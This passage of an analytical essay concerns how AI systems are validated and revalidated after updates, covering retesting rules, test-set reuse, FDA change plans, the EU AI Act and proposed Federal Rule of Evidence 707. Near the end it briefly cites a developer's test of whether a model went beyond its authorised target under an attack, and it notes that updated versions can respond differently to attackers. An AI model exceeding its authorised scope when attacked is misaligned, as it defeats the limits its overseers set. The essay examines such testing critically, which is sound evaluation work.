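Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass. If 20 updates were each worse by exactly the margin, and the tests were independent, at least one would pass with a probability of 64%. Balachandran keeps the total risk at 5% by allotting less of that risk to each later update. Under his schedule, the first update gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%. The schedule guards only against false verdicts, though he presents it as a way to rule out bio-creep. Even if ten verdicts of "less than one point worse" are all correct, the error rate can still rise by almost ten points. To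 prevent that, testers also have to compare each new version with the original.

### Which rule should trigger a retest?

Retesting everything after every update is the safest rule but is rarely affordable. Cheaper rules rely on assumptions about the update.

| Rule | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retest every version in full | Each update costs as much to test as the first version | Delays urgent fixes and encourages reuse of old test cases |
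| Retest in proportion to the change | Experts have to work out what the change could affect | A change that looks minor can have large effects |
| Approve planned changes in advance | Developer and regulator do much of the work before the first release | Covers only changes that somebody foresaw |
| Give each result an expiry date | Testers repeat the work even if nothing has changed | The system can change the day after the test |
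| Validate the update process | The developer needs a long record of well-tested updates | The next update may be unlike the earlier ones |

The evidence needed to validate the process builds up slowly. Even if a developer's last 20 updates all passed thorough tests, up to 14% of its updates could still be bad, at 95% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection to trusting software based on how it was developed.

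Retesting in proportion to the change is probably the best general rule, if testers measure the change instead of judging it from the developer's description. Comparing the two versions on a few thousand real inputs takes little effort and shows which claims about ordinary use need newly labelled data. New safety tests are still needed, because two versions can agree on every ordinary request and respond differently to an attacker. Giving test results an expiry date is also useful because it covers changes in how people use the system.

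### Reusing the test set

Frequent retesting uses up test cases, even secret ones, because a developer who sees every score can keep changes that helped only by luck.

Using fresh cases for every update solves the problem, but expert labels are expensive. A cheaper method is to reuse the same cases and tell the developer only whether each version passed. Ten updates then allow at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible comparisons, one for each history of passes and failures that could precede an update. If the tester divides the 5% risk by 1,023, the chance of wrongly passing even one version stays below 5%, however the developer reacts to the results.

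In the earlier example with 4% disagreement, this stricter test needs about 9,000 questions instead of 2,470. Ten fresh sets would need 24,700 questions in total. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer also learns the scores or which questions the system failed, because the number of possible histories becomes far larger. Even when the guarantee holds, the questions can become less representative as users' needs change.

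### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Medical device manufacturers in the United States generally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets them use a predetermined change control plan to get planned changes approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on such plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024 and a final version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

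FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their expected effects. The more detailed December 2024 text recommends that manufacturers set pass criteria in advance and compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. This limits bio-creep, in which small losses in performance add up over successive updates. A manufacturer that can't resolve a failure must record it and leave the change out. Manufacturers who plan to reuse test data should explain how they will keep developers from learning too much about it.

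In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan doesn't include a way to test it.

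One example is IMVARIA's Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version, which the FDA authorised in 2024, used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, with a margin of ten percentage points.

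| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to 9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to 3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since neither interval comes near a fall of ten points. But the ten-point margin was generous, because it would have allowed sensitivity to fall from 41% to just over 31%, which would mean missing almost a quarter of the patients that version 1 detected.

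The versions agreed on 96.7% of the patients and differed on ten. By the simple bound, the overall error rate on these patients could have changed by at most 3.3 points. The bound on sensitivity is much weaker. If all ten were among the 83 patients with the disease, sensitivity could have changed by up to 12 points. For the 29 patients without a lung-capacity measurement, the device falls back on version 1, so the old evidence still applies in full.

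Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also report a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, but this is probably weaker evidence that nothing changed than it looks. Based on the published counts, the test appears to have compared how often each version reported the disease, which was 63 patients for both. The counts also imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. Applied to accuracy, the test would give a p-value of 0.11.

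The study, some of whose authors work for IMVARIA, used the same patients as the study that supported the original authorisation, so the researchers acknowledge that it is not an independent validation. None of the patients were in the training data, so reusing them once probably does little harm, but the risk grows with each new version tested on them.

### When does an updated system count as new?

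The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), they must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification" (European Commission's *Article 43*). Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Examples in the European Commission's *Recital 128* include a change of operating system or software architecture.

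When a system continues to learn after release, changes in its behaviour don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. This resembles the FDA's approach, but the Act is less specific about what a plan must contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to define the permitted changes. A vague plan could therefore exempt almost any update, and a very narrow one would be of little use.

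The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should update their safety report when they have reason to think a change has materially undermined its conclusions, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since rewritten, called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar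 improvements.

Time limits like these catch small changes that add up. A new set of standing instructions or a weaker filter can change the error rate without any training, so a compute threshold does not catch it.

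## What do courts, regulators and standards bodies require?

In US federal courts, Rule 702's reliability requirements for expert testimony already cover AI output that an expert witness relies on. But a party can offer the output without an expert. For example, a police officer who knows nothing about facial recognition could put a photograph into a program and tell the jury who it identified. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to such testimony, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence.

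Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) lets a party authenticate a computer's output with a written certification instead of a live witness. The certification shows only that the output came from the computer, not that it is correct.

### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same conclusion would have had to meet them. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments. An earlier draft, quoted by Law360, exempted "basic scientific instruments". Neither phrase makes clear whether a breath-alcohol meter, for example, would be exempt.

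Of the 59 written comments submitted on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony, according to ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The Washington Legal Foundation supported the rule's aim but predicted, in WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), that its wording would let in more unreliable testimony. Other critics feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to call one.

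The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, drops the exemption for instruments and requires a party to give notice before using such evidence. The party must still show that the evidence meets the requirements of Rule 702.

The main change is that a party would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances", the court could rely on "other proof" of reliability. The rule doesn't mention error rates, but the committee's explanatory note gives two examples of other proof: convincing validation tests, and objective studies that indicate "a low rate of error".

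The note also lists factors for judges to consider. In the second column, only the licence and the last entry come from the note, and the rest are illustrations.

| Factor in the draft note | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs, including the training data, suit the population involved in the case | Error rates for people of the defendant's age and ethnicity |
| Whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances | Tests on blurred night-time images, if the evidence is one |
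| What records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output | The exact version, settings and input, with the results of repeated runs |
| Whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the other party have access to it | A study by a university, and a licence that lets the other party run its own tests |
| Whether the other party knows enough about how and why the process works | The kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose |

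Reproducing an output shows only that the system is consistent. A program that picks the wrong person every time would pass that check, so the court also needs tests with known answers.

The committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment until it had heard from technical experts, who met in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), an article by a law firm, reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The draft's definition doesn't make this easy, because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which arguably includes a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

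Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 now looks unlikely to go ahead soon. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, judges have to work with the existing rules.

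### Is there a problem to solve?

Some opponents wanted the committee to wait because they saw no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The committee had the same argument about deepfakes, which are fake recordings, images or documents made with AI. Under a separate draft, Rule 901(c), if one party produced enough evidence that an item was fake, the other would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The Justice Department's representative thought the existing rules were adequate because courts have dealt with edited photographs for years. She also warned that a new rule would encourage parties to claim that evidence was fake, and that the technology might change greatly within two years. The federal public defender on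 the committee wanted to publish the draft because he expected the problem to reach the federal courts.

In a survey that seemed to support waiting, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. The survey counted claims, so it included any unfounded ones and missed every fake that nobody noticed. The FBI's fingerprint unit made a similar mistake when it calculated an error rate from the one false identification it knew about.

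Waiting also has a drawback, because federal rules take years to change. Even if the committee had published the deepfake draft in summer 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

### How low is a low error rate?

The note to Rule 707 doesn't define a "low rate of error", and the Supreme Court set no maximum in Daubert. PCAST accepted fingerprint analysis based on two studies whose upper bounds on the false-positive rate were 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. Those bounds are so far apart that PCAST's decision gives judges little guidance on a numerical standard.

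The acceptable error rate also depends on how the system was used. Suppose a facial recognition program makes no false matches in 3,000 comparisons between photographs of different people. The 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is 0.1%. That may be good enough for comparing one suspect with one image from a security camera. But if the police search a database of 100,000 photographs for a match to the image, an error rate at that bound would produce about 100 false matches. The jury therefore needs to know whether the police already had other evidence against the defendant or found him by searching the database.

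An average can also hide a lack of evidence about the relevant group. If the program made no false matches in 5,000 comparisons, the upper bound would be 0.06%. But if only 100 of those comparisons involved people of the defendant's age and ethnicity, the bound for that group would be 3.0%. Asking the note's questions about population and similar circumstances could reveal this difference, provided the study reports its results by group.

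The standard of proof is another source of disagreement. The party offering the evidence has to show that the system is "more likely than not" reliable, whereas scientists usually calculate bounds at 95% confidence. If a program makes no errors in 100 trials, a judge who began by treating all error rates as equally likely could conclude that the true rate is more likely than not below 0.7%, but the 95% upper bound is 3.0%. A judge who hears only that the error rate is "probably below 1%" should therefore ask how probable that is. PCAST's preference for the 95% bound seems right when a false match could send someone to prison.

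### Can a low error rate replace an explanation?

Under the draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party relying on it has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can still show reliability if an expert describes how the system learned and the party shows, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate. This exception would matter more than the general rule for large language models, because nobody can yet fully explain their answers.

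The best argument for demanding an explanation is that lawyers can't cross-examine a program. They can ask a human expert which features of a face mattered, whether poor lighting made the comparison harder, and what would have changed the expert's mind. For a program, the note suggests that lawyers introduce reports, data or their own expert, or point out inconsistencies in its earlier output. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and civil defence lawyers, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether a party can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when the other side has no expert to question.

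As part of its answer, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) tentatively decided to endorse a jury instruction in the note. The May 2026 draft suggests telling jurors that machine-generated evidence is subject to error and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This warning would be more useful with an error rate, because jurors who hear that a system can make mistakes still don't know whether it makes one in 20 cases or one in 20,000.

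An explanation can also reveal something about a particular case that an error rate can't. Suppose a program is wrong once in 1,000 comparisons. If an expert could show that it had matched two photographs because both contained the same background, the jury would know that this comparison was probably wrong. With only the error rate, they would have no reason to doubt it more than any other comparison.

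The opposite argument is that explanations can be convincing but wrong. In the New York DNA case, the developer had a mathematical explanation of why his program could not implicate an innocent person, but PCAST still wanted tests on a range of samples. A rule that accepted explanations without measured error rates could admit a system that is easy to understand but often wrong, and exclude a more accurate system that nobody can explain.

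Courts also accept human experts who can't fully explain their judgments, such as fingerprint examiners, which is why PCAST relied on black-box studies. The Justice Department has denied that such studies are the only way to establish an examiner's error rate, but that doesn't settle whether a good study could be enough for a machine. Some commenters on Rule 707 thought it could, and that requiring an expert every time was too strict if unbiased validation tests could show that a system was reliable.

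They also raised the possibility that future AI systems could be "self-validating", which would make a requirement for experts outdated. That idea deserves more suspicion, because a system that checks its own answers can miss its own mistakes, and someone would still have to measure how often that happens using answers known from another source.

A court should probably require a relevant error rate whether or not anyone can explain the system. Access to the system could then make up for some of what the defence loses by not being able to cross-examine it. A defence expert could crop the photograph, change the lighting or add pictures of similar-looking people, and see whether the program still picks the defendant. The expert doesn't need to know how the program works to run these tests. But they take time and money, and a defendant who can't afford an expert may get little benefit from a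 licence to run the software.

### Should AI evidence follow the rules for experts?

Another dispute concerns the wording of Rule 702, which was written for human experts. At a hearing in January 2026, a witness argued that judges should not have to translate the "vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The witness wanted the committee to write separate standards for machines, even if that took longer.

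Separate standards for AI output could refer directly to sample size, system version and test conditions, none of which Rule 702 mentions. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, objected that many parties present AI output through an expert. In those cases, the judge would have to apply one standard to the output and another to the expert's use of it. A more detailed explanatory note might achieve much the same without that complication, and the May 2026 draft provides some of that detail.

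Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes using the rules on hearsay instead. These rules generally stop witnesses from telling a court what another person told them, with many exceptions. According to the abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI.

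The committee thought the hearsay rule probably didn't apply, because its remedy for unreliable statements is cross-examination, and an AI system can't be cross-examined. This is a weak objection to Bellin's proposal, because courts also exclude statements by people who are unavailable for cross-examination, and admit some of them under exceptions. One exception, Rule 807, requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, which a good validation study might provide. Bellin's approach would exclude the officer's testimony by default, which seems sensible when nobody has measured how often a chatbot names the wrong person.

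### What do regulators and standards bodies ask for?

The EU's AI Act is more explicit than the draft US rule. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for specific groups of people. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. None of these duties applies before December 2027.

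The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate, and a single limit would make little sense for systems as different as hiring tools and medical devices. A bigger weakness is that Article 15 doesn't expressly require providers to declare a sample size or a confidence interval. Suppose two companies both declare 98% accuracy, one after 50 tests and the other after 50,000. A customer who sees only that figure can't tell that the exact 95% confidence interval is about 89% to almost 100% for the first company and 97.9% to 98.1% for the second.

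The choice of metric can mislead a customer just as badly. A provider could truthfully declare 99% accuracy for the detector in the first base-rate example, even though 91% of its alarms were false. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and these will largely determine how useful the declarations are.

In the United States, NIST has published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. It recommends that evaluators quantify the statistical uncertainty in their results, share details of how they ran the test, and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. These recommendations come closer to a full account of an error rate than Article 15's requirements do, but the guide is voluntary. A customer could make it binding by writing it into a contract.

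California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. The act doesn't set a maximum error rate or require developers to publish a confidence bound. A developer could therefore report that its tests found no serious risk without saying how many trials it ran, which readers would need to know to judge that result.

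### What do developers publish?

Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found that few of these results come with the counts behind them. Any developer could supply these basic figures without revealing trade secrets.

A result of zero failures is especially hard to interpret without the number of trials. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test built from the Hugging Face attack. If the test had 50 independent cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 cases, the upper bound would be 0.3%. OpenAI later warns, correctly, about reliability in other settings, but readers would need a bound to see how much uncertainty remains even in the setting it tested.

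System cards also don't show what a court would ask about, such as how often a model identifies the wrong suspect or misreads a contract. They report scores on things like coding, science and requests for dangerous information. A party relying on the model's output under the draft note would need tests on similar material, with the same version and instructions. The developer may never have run such tests, because it can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The party that chooses the use is often in a better position to pay for them, provided the developer keeps the old version available long enough for the other side to repeat them.
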